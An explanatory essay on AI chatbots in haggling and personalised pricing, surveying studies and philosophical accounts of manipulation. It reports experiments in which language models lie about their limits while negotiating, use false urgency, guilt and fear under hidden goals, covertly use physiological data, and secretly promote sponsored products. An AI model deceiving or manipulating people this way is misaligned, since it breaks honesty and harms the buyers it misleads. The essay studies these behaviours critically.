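The chatbot Nibble can trade a discount for something the shop wants, such as an email address, a second purchase or a quick decision. RetailWire's *Do Online Shoppers Want To Haggle?* explains that the retailer decides what discounts Nibble can give. A chatbot like this can charge people different amounts without any data on them beforehand. The shopper who haggled paid £76, while anyone who ignored the chatbot paid £88. If people who care more about price are more likely to haggle, the shop gets some of the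 benefit of personalised pricing without predicting who they are.

Language models don't yet seem to be naturally good at selling for a profit. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) ran 7,500 negotiations in which either a language model or a seller following simple rules bargained with a simulated buyer, whose limits and bargaining habits were hidden. The language models closed more than 99% of their deals, but even the best of them earned only slightly more than a seller that chose prices at random, and far less than one that followed a simple rule for making concessions. A shop that judged its chatbot by completed sales would miss this problem. The models had no special training, and real shoppers may respond differently from the simulated ones.

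Google's shopping tools use conversation to target discounts rather than to haggle. In January 2026, Google began testing Direct Offers, which show discounts in its AI search to people who seem ready to buy. Retailers choose the offers in advance and Google's AI decides when to show them, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google brings personalised deals to AI shopping, shifts ads beyond search links*. Critics feared that Google's shopping plans would lead to surveillance pricing. Search Engine Journal reports that Google responded that Direct Offers could only lower prices or add benefits such as free shipping.

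A retailer can personalise prices by choosing who gets a discount. If a lamp has a list price of $100 and the AI offers $20 off only to shoppers who seem hesitant, keen shoppers pay $100 and hesitant ones pay $80. Nobody pays more than the list price, but a retailer that expects to give many discounts has a reason to set a higher one.

Buyers can also use software to bargain for them. CarEdge, a US car-buying service, offers an AI agent that negotiates with dealers by email and text. The company told Fortune (2025) that the agent saves users more than $1,000 on average, though it wasn't clear what they would have paid without the agent. The agent's main advantage may be information, since CarEdge has data from hundreds of thousands of sales and a person buys a car only every few years.

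*When Agents Shop for You* argues that a buyer's agent can also reveal what its owner would pay by acting faithfully in character for them. Suppose the bicycle buyer tells his agent that he is a lawyer who rides to work every day and hates wasting time. The agent asks about the best frames and next-day delivery, and never about second-hand models. Without buying any data about him, a seller could infer from these questions that he would pay a high price, and deleting his cookies wouldn't prevent that.

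## Tailoring the words: false claims, pressure and personalised persuasion

A negotiator can choose both a price and what to say about it, while a price on a website usually comes without an argument. Suppose the bicycle seller thinks the buyer would pay up to $90, and she wants more than $65, the price that would split the surplus evenly. She could try any of these techniques.

| Technique | What she might say | What it acts on |
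|---|---|---|
| False claim about her position | "I've already been offered $75" | His belief about her limit |
| High opening price | "I'm asking $120" | The figure he starts thinking from |
| Invented deadline | "Someone else is coming at five" | His attention, and the time he has to check other shops |
| Emotional appeal | "It was my late father's" | His feelings about paying her less |
| Argument matched to a profile | "It'll cut your commute by 20 minutes" | What the bicycle is worth to him, and so his limit |

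Some of these depend more than others on knowing the buyer. A false rival offer of $60 may achieve nothing, since by Muthoo's argument the buyer was going to pay $65 anyway. If she claims an offer of $95, he will walk away. The lie is most useful somewhere between $65 and $90, so with a good estimate of his limit she can judge how high a false offer to claim without losing the sale.

### False claims

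Zhu and colleagues measured how often language models lie when they negotiate with each other. GPT-5 checked each transcript against both sides' private instructions. It counted a concrete factual claim as a lie if the speaker made up leverage that wasn't in the instructions (such as a boss's veto) or misstated its own limit, its outside option or the rules. Opinions, arithmetic mistakes and vague remarks like "budget is tight" did not count.

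The table gives the number of lies per 100 messages for some of the 13 models, running without planning software. One message can contain several lies.

| Model | All scenarios | Price only | Several terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 29 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 36 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 50 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 24 | 48 |

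Twelve of the 13 models lied more when haggling only over price. The rate for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes are hard to check. The exception, Gemini 3 Pro, lied half as often. Planning software had no consistent effect. In price-only bargaining, it cut GPT-5's rate from 29 to 13 and raised GPT-4.1's from 38 to 62.

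These rates are rough, because readers disagree about what counts as a lie. Two people who checked 96 transcripts agreed only moderately on the number of lies in each (a correlation of 0.64). GPT-5's counts correlated with the two people's average at 0.755, the best of the eight models that Zhu and colleagues tried as judges. The eight judges agreed rather poorly with one another, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. OpenAI's judges also counted about six more lies per 100 messages from OpenAI's own models than the other judges did. So the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 means little, but the one between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is probably real.

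Models that lied more than their opponents got slightly better deals. In 3,270 deals with several terms, a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus on average. That is a very large gap, and a more typical one of 0.575 lies per message (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.9 points, or 93 cents of a $50 surplus.

The lies may not have caused even that, because nobody assigned them at random. The analysis accounts for which models were playing, so the result isn't just due to some strong models also being frequent liars. But a model that bargains aggressively in one negotiation may both bluff more and demand more, and the demands, rather than the bluffs, may win the surplus. The analysis also leaves out negotiations that ended without a deal, including any that a lie ruined, and the price-only bargaining, where most models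 lied more.

### Opening anchors

An anchor is an opening figure that pulls the final price towards itself, and it can do this without any false statement. It can work through attention, if the buyer starts from $120 and doesn't adjust far enough, or through belief, because a seller who asks for $120 seems unlikely to accept $40.

Language models are susceptible to anchoring by other models. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two copies of GPT-4o bargaining over an apartment. The seller opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150. When instructed to anchor, it opened at $2,850 and settled for $2,400. In 32 of 50 such comparisons, the buyer was more satisfied with the anchored deal, even though anchored prices were higher. In the apartment example, the anchored buyer did get a bigger discount, $450 instead of $400. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before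 it replies, resisted anchoring better and got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated camera sales. The models agreed on higher prices when the seller opened at $550 rather than $520, and on lower prices when the buyer made the first offer.

Correlations between opening offers and final terms are harder to interpret. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found much stronger correlations when the buyer opened than when the seller did. But only the buyer knew whether demand was high, and a buyer who needs more units will ask for more at the start and end up with more, even if the opening figure has no psychological effect.

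All of these experiments had models on both sides, and none compared an anchor tailored to a particular counterpart with a high anchor used for everyone. A seller that always opens high, as o3 did in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, may get most of the benefit of a tailored anchor.

### Pressure and emotion

An invented deadline gives the buyer less time to check another shop and makes waiting seem riskier. The largest test of such pressure on people is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a risky investment fund. The others read cards that argued for the same side.

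One version of Gemini had instructions to use manipulative techniques, including false urgency or scarcity, fear, guilt and social pressure. Another had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between two funds, then decided whether to stake a small bonus (about $1 in the US) on their choice. They were more likely to stake it after talking to either version of Gemini than after reading the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may simply have helped people engage with the technical details.

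This doesn't show that a false deadline is harmless. The researchers counted the techniques only in conversations about public policy, where they appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies with the manipulative instructions and 8.8% without them. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning other people. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned others. As with the lies, Gemini chose when to use each technique, so it may have turned to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

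Two studies tested how anger affects bargaining between language models. *EvoEmo* (2025) found that buyers who stayed angry or disgusted often got better prices from sellers. GPT-5-mini conceded to anger and disgust but not to sadness or fear, and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely reacted to any of them. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) also found that angry buyers won larger concessions, but they rarely reached a deal. Happy buyers won the smallest concessions and closed the most deals. Anger therefore works much like a tougher price demand, because it gets a better deal if the other side gives in but raises the chance of no deal.

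A negotiator could also adjust its tone to its counterpart's mood. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) shows that software can recognise emotions in people's written disputes and track how anger escalates them. It proposes using these readings to intervene before a dispute worsens, but a seller could use them to decide when to apply pressure.

A model can also infer a person's state from physiological data. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received data on the wearer's heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state, adapt its tone and never mention the signals. People moved towards the model's position in 25 of these 47 conversations, compared with 12 of the other 46. The participants didn't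 know about the data until halfway through the study.

The model that received the data also had extra instructions, so the data may not explain the whole difference. For example, it asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more confident. In a pilot test, though, judges saw emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the model had both the data and instructions to use it, and in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. Because there were only 24 participants and no money was at stake, the result should be tested in a larger study.

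### Arguments matched to a profile

Someone selling a bike can talk about speed to a buyer who commutes and about the saddle to one with back pain. A language model can tailor messages like this for thousands of people at almost no cost. Early tests had mixed results on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. In four studies by Matz and colleagues with 1,788 people, summarised in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), personalised ChatGPT messages had significantly more influence than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from fitting political messages to demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that their result might be a lower bound, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

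The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

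People who debated GPT-4 equipped with a profile of them had 81% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human without one. That figure includes both the effect of the profile and the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Compared with GPT-4 without a profile, the odds were 49% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that fixed a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07. The profile may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Human debaters who received a profile did no better than those who didn't.

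A far larger study found a real but tiny benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They personalised the arguments in three ways:

- They told the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations labelled with people's opinions and demographics.
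- They trained a second model to use such data to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

A typical conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than 1 point. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect by 27%.

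Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but their claims also became less reliable. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

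The two studies are compatible, because the wide interval in the debate study includes effects as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. A profile may also have been more useful in the debates, where GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each of three stages and so had little chance to learn about its opponent or to win by presenting many facts. The British participants exchanged an average of seven turns with the model. In a conversation that long, people reveal a good deal about what they think, and a model without a profile can respond to it. Similarly, a bicycle seller who has chatted with a buyer for ten minutes would gain less from a file on him than a seller who can send only one message.

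The kind of data may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement in this research to differences in how studies personalise, and cites work suggesting that personality and moral values are more useful than demographics. For a sale, the most useful facts are probably practical ones, such as how the buyer would use the bicycle and what else he has looked at.

### When money is at stake

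A survey participant loses nothing by changing a political opinion, but a bicycle buyer knows that the seller keeps every extra dollar she talks him into paying, so he has much more reason to doubt her. Few experiments on personalised persuasion involve money, and those that do use small amounts.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, asked people to divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities. The charities' appeals, written by GPT-4.5 or by humans, were either generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a very different reader. GPT-4.5's appeals raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments, which had 658 and 642 participants. Personalisation raised donations only in the second experiment, while mismatched appeals reduced them in the first. A negotiator with an inaccurate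 profile of its counterpart could therefore do worse than one with no profile.

An online shopping experiment found a much larger effect of persuasion, though it did not isolate personalisation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the books were secretly sponsored.

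| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent and no labels | 40.7% |

The results were similar for all five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without a warning, only 22% of the people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias.

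The chatbots related sponsored books to the reader's tastes much more often than other books, and the more they did this, the more likely people were to choose a sponsored book. But success was more closely associated with talking down the alternatives, either by adding warnings about them or by describing them perfunctorily. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims. A bicycle seller could similarly mention that the shop's model is heavy and its service slow. If the buyer then values the shop's bicycle less, the most he will pay for hers rises, even though she has said nothing about her own bicycle.

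The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which product people choose, but not that it can make them pay more. Participants spent nothing, and when they could swap their book for $1, only 30 to 39% kept it. People who would give up a book for a dollar had little reason to resist a recommendation. The persuasive chatbots didn't make people significantly more likely to keep their book, so there is no sign that they made anyone willing to pay more for it.

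These experiments leave out bargaining. None of them had a person haggle over a price for real money with a model that had a profile of them in only some cases. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that personalised its messages, and most of the studies it reviewed used simple one-off tasks, such as rating a single message. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) is closer to a negotiation because it gives an AI agent ten rounds to talk a person out of $100, but the money is imaginary.

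## When tailoring an offer becomes manipulation

Suppose the bicycle seller, whose minimum is still $40, knows that the buyer would pay up to $90. She could use this knowledge in several ways, and most people would object to some more than others.

| Case | What the seller does |
|---|---|
| Silent offer | Asks for $85 and says nothing about how she chose the price |
| False minimum | Asks for $85 and falsely says she can't take less |
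| Late offer | Waits until he is tired or desperate, then asks for $85 |
| Invented rival | Falsely says someone else will pay $85 this evening |
| Misleading comparison | Makes the bicycle seem better value than it is, which raises his limit to $110, then asks for $105 |
| $45 offer | Works out that a poorer buyer can't pay more than $50, and asks him for $45 |

She predicts the buyer's limit equally well every time. If only some of these cases are manipulation, the difference must be in how she uses the prediction.

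### Deception, exploitation and manipulation

To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false. The false minimum and the invented rival are lies, but the misleading comparison can deceive even if every statement in it is true. She might truthfully say that the new model costs $250 without mentioning that it has an electric motor.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which doesn't require any false belief. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996), a standard account, allows that an exploitative deal can benefit both sides and have their informed consent. A driver stuck in a snowstorm may gladly pay $500 for a ten-minute tow, and the tow operator may still be exploiting him. Wertheimer's test of a fair price is roughly what informed people would pay in a competitive market. By that standard, the silent offer may not be exploitative. If the shop across town charges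 $90 for an identical bicycle, $85 is a small bargain, however well the seller has read the buyer. But if bicycles like it usually sell for $65, and his limit is $90 only because he has no time to look around, she is charging him $20 more than the usual price because he is in a hurry.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions." The tow operator doesn't manipulate the driver, because the driver reasons well about a bad situation. Manipulation can also lead to a fair price. If the seller makes the buyer feel guilty for haggling and he agrees to $65, she has manipulated him even though the price splits the surplus evenly.

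### Hidden influence

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. They treat covertness as essential to manipulation, and the exploitation of weaknesses as the means.

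The silent offer doesn't fit this definition well. The buyer can see the price and think about it for as long as he likes, and being willing to pay $90 for a bicycle isn't a weakness in his reasoning. He can't see the estimate behind the price, but people rarely know everything behind an offer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer that people manage without full knowledge by making reliable assumptions about why others are trying to influence them, and that a hidden influence defeats those assumptions.

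The buyer of a second-hand bicycle correctly assumes that the seller is asking for as much as she thinks she can get. A shopper on a website may assume that everyone sees the same price. If the shop has set the price for that shopper alone and is relying on them not to suspect it, the influence is hidden in the relevant sense. So the same $85 offer, made without explaining how the price was set, could be unobjectionable on a doorstep and manipulative on a website.

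The main objection to this account is that some manipulation happens in the open. People usually notice when someone nags them or tries to make them feel guilty, but sometimes give in anyway. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip still makes the decision himself, even if for a bad reason.

They also hold that manipulation harms people by undermining their autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes this, arguing that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous. On that view, showing that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous requires experiments, not just a definition.

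### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers, which are beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and the person's attention should be on the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks he has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move any of these away from where they should be.

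Whether someone is manipulating another person depends on what they think would be ideal for that person. If the seller says "It was my late father's" because she thinks the buyer ought to know the bicycle's history, she isn't manipulating him. She is manipulating him if she says it because she expects sympathy to stop him haggling, and thinks sympathy has nothing to do with what he should pay. The words and their effect may be the same in both cases.

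Taken literally, this account would make almost every negotiator a manipulator, because Noggle also counts deliberately leaving out relevant facts as manipulation. His example is a charity that doesn't mention how much of its income goes on salaries and other overheads. In the silent offer, the seller doesn't mention that she would take $40, and hardly any fact could be more relevant to a buyer deciding whether to pay $85.

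One way to distinguish the two cases is by whether the silence leaves someone with a false belief. Donors assume that most of their money goes to the cause, so the charity's silence leaves them mistaken. The buyer knows that the seller has a minimum and is keeping it to herself, so her silence leaves him uncertain but not mistaken.

### Reasons used only because they work

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator can succeed without doing either. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell a friend a big lie in two months. To earn the friend's trust, he spends those months giving sensible advice and making sound arguments. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he said was true and useful, but the friend would feel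 manipulated on learning of the plan.

Gorin argues that manipulators care about whether a reason will work rather than whether it is good. Good reasons often work, so manipulators use them too. A shopping assistant could do the same by giving honest recommendations for a year so that its users would trust it when it began promoting sponsored products.

The bicycle seller might truthfully tell the buyer that the bicycle would save him 20 minutes on his way to work. Gorin's explanation suggests that even this could be manipulative if she would have said anything that worked. His explanation therefore seems to cover much ordinary selling. Gorin can accept this more easily than most, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, or even that there is always some moral reason against it. His account is harder to apply to the silent offer, because the seller gives no argument. The price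 itself is a real reason to buy, since the bicycle is worth $90 to the buyer and costs him $85.

### Pressure

Other philosophers place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, as pressure that is hard but possible to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

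The silent offer puts no pressure on the buyer beyond requiring him to pay for the bicycle. The invented rival does, because the buyer now has to decide by this evening. But a real rival would put him under the same pressure, and telling him about a real one would help him. The lie therefore explains what is wrong with inventing a rival better than the pressure does. Pressure better explains what is wrong with guilt trips and repeated messages, since those can work without deceiving anyone. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

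### The accounts applied to the bicycle

None of these philosophers discuss the bicycle seller, so the verdicts in this table come from applying their accounts to her.

| Case | Hidden influence | Noggle | Gorin | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent offer | No, but perhaps on a website | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| False minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Late offer to a tired buyer | If he doesn't realise why she waited | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
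| Late offer to a desperate buyer | No | No | Probably not | Not unless she caused it |
| Invented rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $45 offer | No, but perhaps on a website | No | Probably not | No |

Tiredness and desperation lead to different verdicts because only tiredness affects how well the buyer thinks. Suppose he has decided not to go above $70, but at eleven at night he agrees to $85 just to end the conversation. In a more recent account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he counts giving in against one's better judgement, as this buyer does, as a mistake. A desperate buyer may not be making one. If he needs the bicycle for work on Monday and the shop has closed for the weekend, paying $85 on Sunday evening may be his best option,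 and anyone who objects to that price is objecting to exploitation rather than manipulation.

The seller could also cause the buyer's desperation. Suppose she knows about his Monday deadline and stops answering his messages on Saturday, so that the shop will be closed by the time she replies. She has changed his options without affecting his reasoning. The encyclopedia gives a similar example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a hospital bed convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist knows he is lying, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. People would say that he manipulated both the officer and the psychiatrist, though he affected only the officer's beliefs. Philosophers haven't settled how the two kinds of manipulation differ. An automated seller that had inferred a buyer's deadline could also limit his options just by replying slowly.

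The misleading comparison is the most harmful of the six. With the false minimum or the invented rival, the seller can't get more than $90 from the buyer, so the buyer still gains something from the deal. With the misleading comparison, the seller raises the limit that normally protects the buyer from bad deals. The buyer then pays $105 for a bicycle that was worth $90 to him and ends up $15 worse off than if he hadn't bought it.

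### The case for calling it haggling

Someone who wants to defend the silent offer could argue as follows:

1. People have always guessed each other's limits and set their prices accordingly.
2. The buyer is free to refuse, and if he accepts, he is better off than he would be without a deal.
3. The offer doesn't give him any false beliefs.
4. An offer that someone is free to refuse, and that gives him no false beliefs, isn't manipulation.

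The silent offer therefore isn't manipulation, whether the seller got the $90 figure from the buyer's face or from a computer.

Negotiators have guessed at each other's limits for so long that people expect it, and an influence people expect isn't hidden. But negotiators have also long lied about rival buyers, so history alone can't show that a practice is acceptable.

The freedom to refuse also doesn't rule out manipulation, since the buyer who falls for the misleading comparison is free to refuse too. The philosopher Sarah Buss points out that manipulators typically rely on their targets to make their own choices. The second premise does show that the silent offer leaves the buyer better off than no deal. *Big Data and Personalized Pricing* (Steinberg, 2019) describes a related argument by Elegido, who treats a person's agreement to a price as evidence that the purchase was worth it to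 them. If someone just misses a sale at $4 and buys the product for $20 anyway, nobody has wronged them. Why should it be different if the seller charges them $20 and somebody else $4?

Whether the third premise is true depends on the setting. A high asking price could make the buyer think that the seller's minimum is high too, but both sides of a haggle know that opening prices are inflated. A price tag in a shop, however, suggests that everyone pays the same.

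The fourth premise is false as it stands, because a guilt trip can leave someone free to refuse and cause no false beliefs. The defender can repair it by adding that the offer mustn't exploit a weakness, provoke an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or put the buyer under undue pressure. The silent offer meets these conditions too. The argument then works for a haggle between two people, but it works for a personalised price on a website only if shoppers know the price may be personalised.

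### A better guess, in one direction, from hidden data

Accuracy alone doesn't turn haggling into manipulation, though critics can reply that a machine's estimate of the buyer's limit is far more accurate than a person's guess. A seller who knows that the limit is $90 affects the buyer's reasoning no more than one who thinks it is between $70 and $110. Accuracy does affect how much money the buyer keeps, because an unsure seller has to leave room for error. This is a complaint about fairness, and it is stronger against the systems people fear than against real ones like ZipRecruiter's, whose estimates were far from perfect.

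The buyer also can't guess the seller's position in return. When two people haggle over a bicycle, the buyer may notice that the seller keeps looking at her watch. A pricing system shows no such signs, and it draws on thousands of past sales while he may be making his first purchase in years. This too is unfairness rather than manipulation, because he can know he is at a disadvantage, reason correctly about it, and still get a worse deal.

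The complaint that the seller conceals the basis of her estimate is closer to a complaint about manipulation, but it combines two objections. The first is about privacy. If the seller had bought the buyer's browsing history, he could object to her having it even if she sold him the bicycle for $45 out of kindness, or decided not to sell at all. Since this objection doesn't depend on what she offers him, it can't be an objection to manipulation. The second is that she may be relying on him to believe something false, such as that everyone pays $85. If she is, the concealment makes the offer manipulative.

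Sophie Gibert (2023), whose view the encyclopedia summarises, argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right. If she is correct, what matters is whether the seller lied to the buyer, invaded his privacy or treated him unfairly, and asking whether the seller also manipulated him adds nothing. But it is hard to show that every wrongful case violates such a right. For example, it isn't obvious which right a seller violates by wearing down a tired buyer.

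### The ethics of charging people different prices

A seller who always asks for $5 less than the buyer's limit will ask one person for $85 and another for $45. Many people would call the higher price greedy and the lower one generous, although she set both by the same rule. An objection to how she chooses her prices must therefore apply to both, while an objection to the results can apply to only one.

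Steinberg considers the extreme case where companies know the most each customer would pay and charge exactly that. In his example, Bill would pay $20 for a gallon of milk and Alex would pay $4. If the shop charges everyone $5, Bill buys the milk for $15 less than he was willing to pay, and Alex goes without. If it charges each of them the most they would pay, both get milk and the shop takes in $24 instead of $5. Steinberg argues that this makes people more equal in two ways. Bill no longer gains more from the purchase than Alex does, and people with more money pay more, which makes it harder for them to accumulate wealth.

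These benefits are weaker than they sound. Bill and Alex's equal gain from the milk is zero, and Bill's extra $15 goes to the shop, not to Alex. If the shop's owners are richer than Bill, personalised pricing could narrow the gap between customers while widening the gap between customers and owners.

Steinberg concludes that personalised pricing is wrong. One objection he considers is that people should be able to see what good a price difference does. Bus passengers, for example, know why pensioners pay less. But when it came out in 2000 that Amazon had charged customers different prices for the same DVDs, nobody could point to a purpose other than profit, and the public reacted badly. His main objection is that personalised pricing puts an unreasonable burden on people who want to negotiate or shop around. As a result, they benefit little from taking part in the market, although markets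 exist partly to benefit the people who take part in them.

This objection barely applies to the bicycle seller, because her buyer can make a counteroffer or go to the shop across town. It would apply much more strongly if every shop he could go to had the same estimate of his limit and no reason to undercut the others. As Steinberg notes, companies can price this way only if they have considerable market power, so the concern is with monopolies and markets with few sellers.

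Other work judges personalised pricing by its results. Coker and Izaret (2021) built a model in which it did better ethically than a single price. *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?* extended the model, ran simulations and found that this result depended crucially on the input values. We can't judge whether personalised prices are fair without knowing who pays more and who pays less.

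### Would the offer survive disclosure?

A simple test for manipulation is whether an offer would still work if the other person knew how it was made. Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, similarly thought that a chain of events is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The test correctly identifies all three of the seller's deceptions as manipulation, because the false minimum, the invented rival and the misleading comparison would each stop working if she explained them.

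The test gives the wrong answer for the silent offer. If the seller said, "I'm asking for $85 because I know you'd pay $90," the buyer might well be annoyed and offer $60, so her offer counts as manipulation under the test. But so does his if he opens at $60, because it would also stop working if he explained that he would go up to $90. All haggling depends on each side not knowing the other's limit, so all of it would fail the test.

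The $45 offer could fail as well. A poor buyer might be happy to accept it, but refuse out of pride if he heard that the seller had chosen the price because he looked as if he couldn't afford more. His refusal would show that she had been tactless in telling him, not that she had been manipulating him.

The test also misses some manipulation, because a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. The buyer who is too tired to argue at eleven at night may know exactly why the seller waited. In the online experiment with sponsored books, a warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only a small part of the chatbot's influence. The test would also pass the late offer to a desperate buyer, who would pay even if the seller told him that she had waited for the shop to close. The test is right that this offer isn't manipulative, but the offer may still be exploitative, and someone who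 used the test to decide whether it was acceptable would overlook that.

Whether a tailored offer is manipulative also depends on how much the seller discloses. Shoppers might accept a notice that prices vary between customers, but not one that gave the company's estimate of the most they would pay. Clegg, Hofstetter and Seele (2019), in *On the Ethics of Personalized Pricing*, argue that openness about personalised prices doesn't benefit a company if customers have no way to influence the price. Customers have good reason to leave if they learn that a formula has put them in a higher-priced group and they can't do anything about it. A company could therefore lose sales by disclosing its methods even if it had never manipulated anyone.

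A better test is whether the explanation would correct a mistake that the seller had caused or was relying on. If she explains the silent offer or the $45 offer, the buyer gains useful information but doesn't discover that he was wrong about anything. If she explains the invented rival, he discovers that nobody else wanted the bicycle. If a website explains that its price was only for him, he may discover that he was wrong to think everyone paid the same. This test still has trouble with the tired buyer, who has no false belief to correct. It covers him only if giving in against his own judgement also counts as a mistake. Noggle now argues that it does, but other philosophers may not accept that.

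### Bluffing by shared rules

The best-known defence of lying about one's minimum is Albert Carr's 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" Carr compared business to poker, where it is "right and proper to bluff a friend" (quoted in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). Poker players hide their strength and intentions without anyone thinking worse of the game, and Carr thought business should be judged the same way. As Theology of Work explains the argument, bluffing in business isn't deception because everyone knows the rules.

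A bluff can deceive someone who knows that bluffing is allowed. A poker player may wrongly believe that an opponent has a strong hand, but the bluff is fair because everyone in the game has accepted that risk. Similarly, a buyer who knows that sellers exaggerate may still believe a seller who falsely says she can't go below $85. If both of them treat such statements as part of haggling, she has deceived him but arguably hasn't wronged him.

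Critics have questioned whether business is enough like poker. A teaching outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, notes that people's livelihoods are at stake in business, that not everyone involved has accepted the supposed rules, and that people can't avoid buying and selling as easily as they can avoid poker. *Of Dice and Men* adds that Carr treats poker and games in general as the same thing, although only some games involve bluffing. Even if business is a game, it might be more like chess, where both players can see all the pieces.

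Carr's defence also covers fewer people than it may seem to. He was writing about people in their "office lives", who stop being private citizens and become players in a game. That description fits two companies whose purchasing software negotiates a supply contract, but not someone buying groceries on a phone after work, who is acting as a private citizen and may not know they are in a game.

A person facing a machine has accepted the rules only if they know that the price is negotiable and that the machine may be bluffing. Someone who haggles with a shop's chatbot knows the first but may not know the second. "This is the lowest price I can offer" sounds like bargaining when a person says it, but like company policy when a computer does. Shen and Jin found that people pushed back less against an algorithm's offers because they thought it was better informed, which suggests that many people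 don't treat a machine's figures as bargaining moves.

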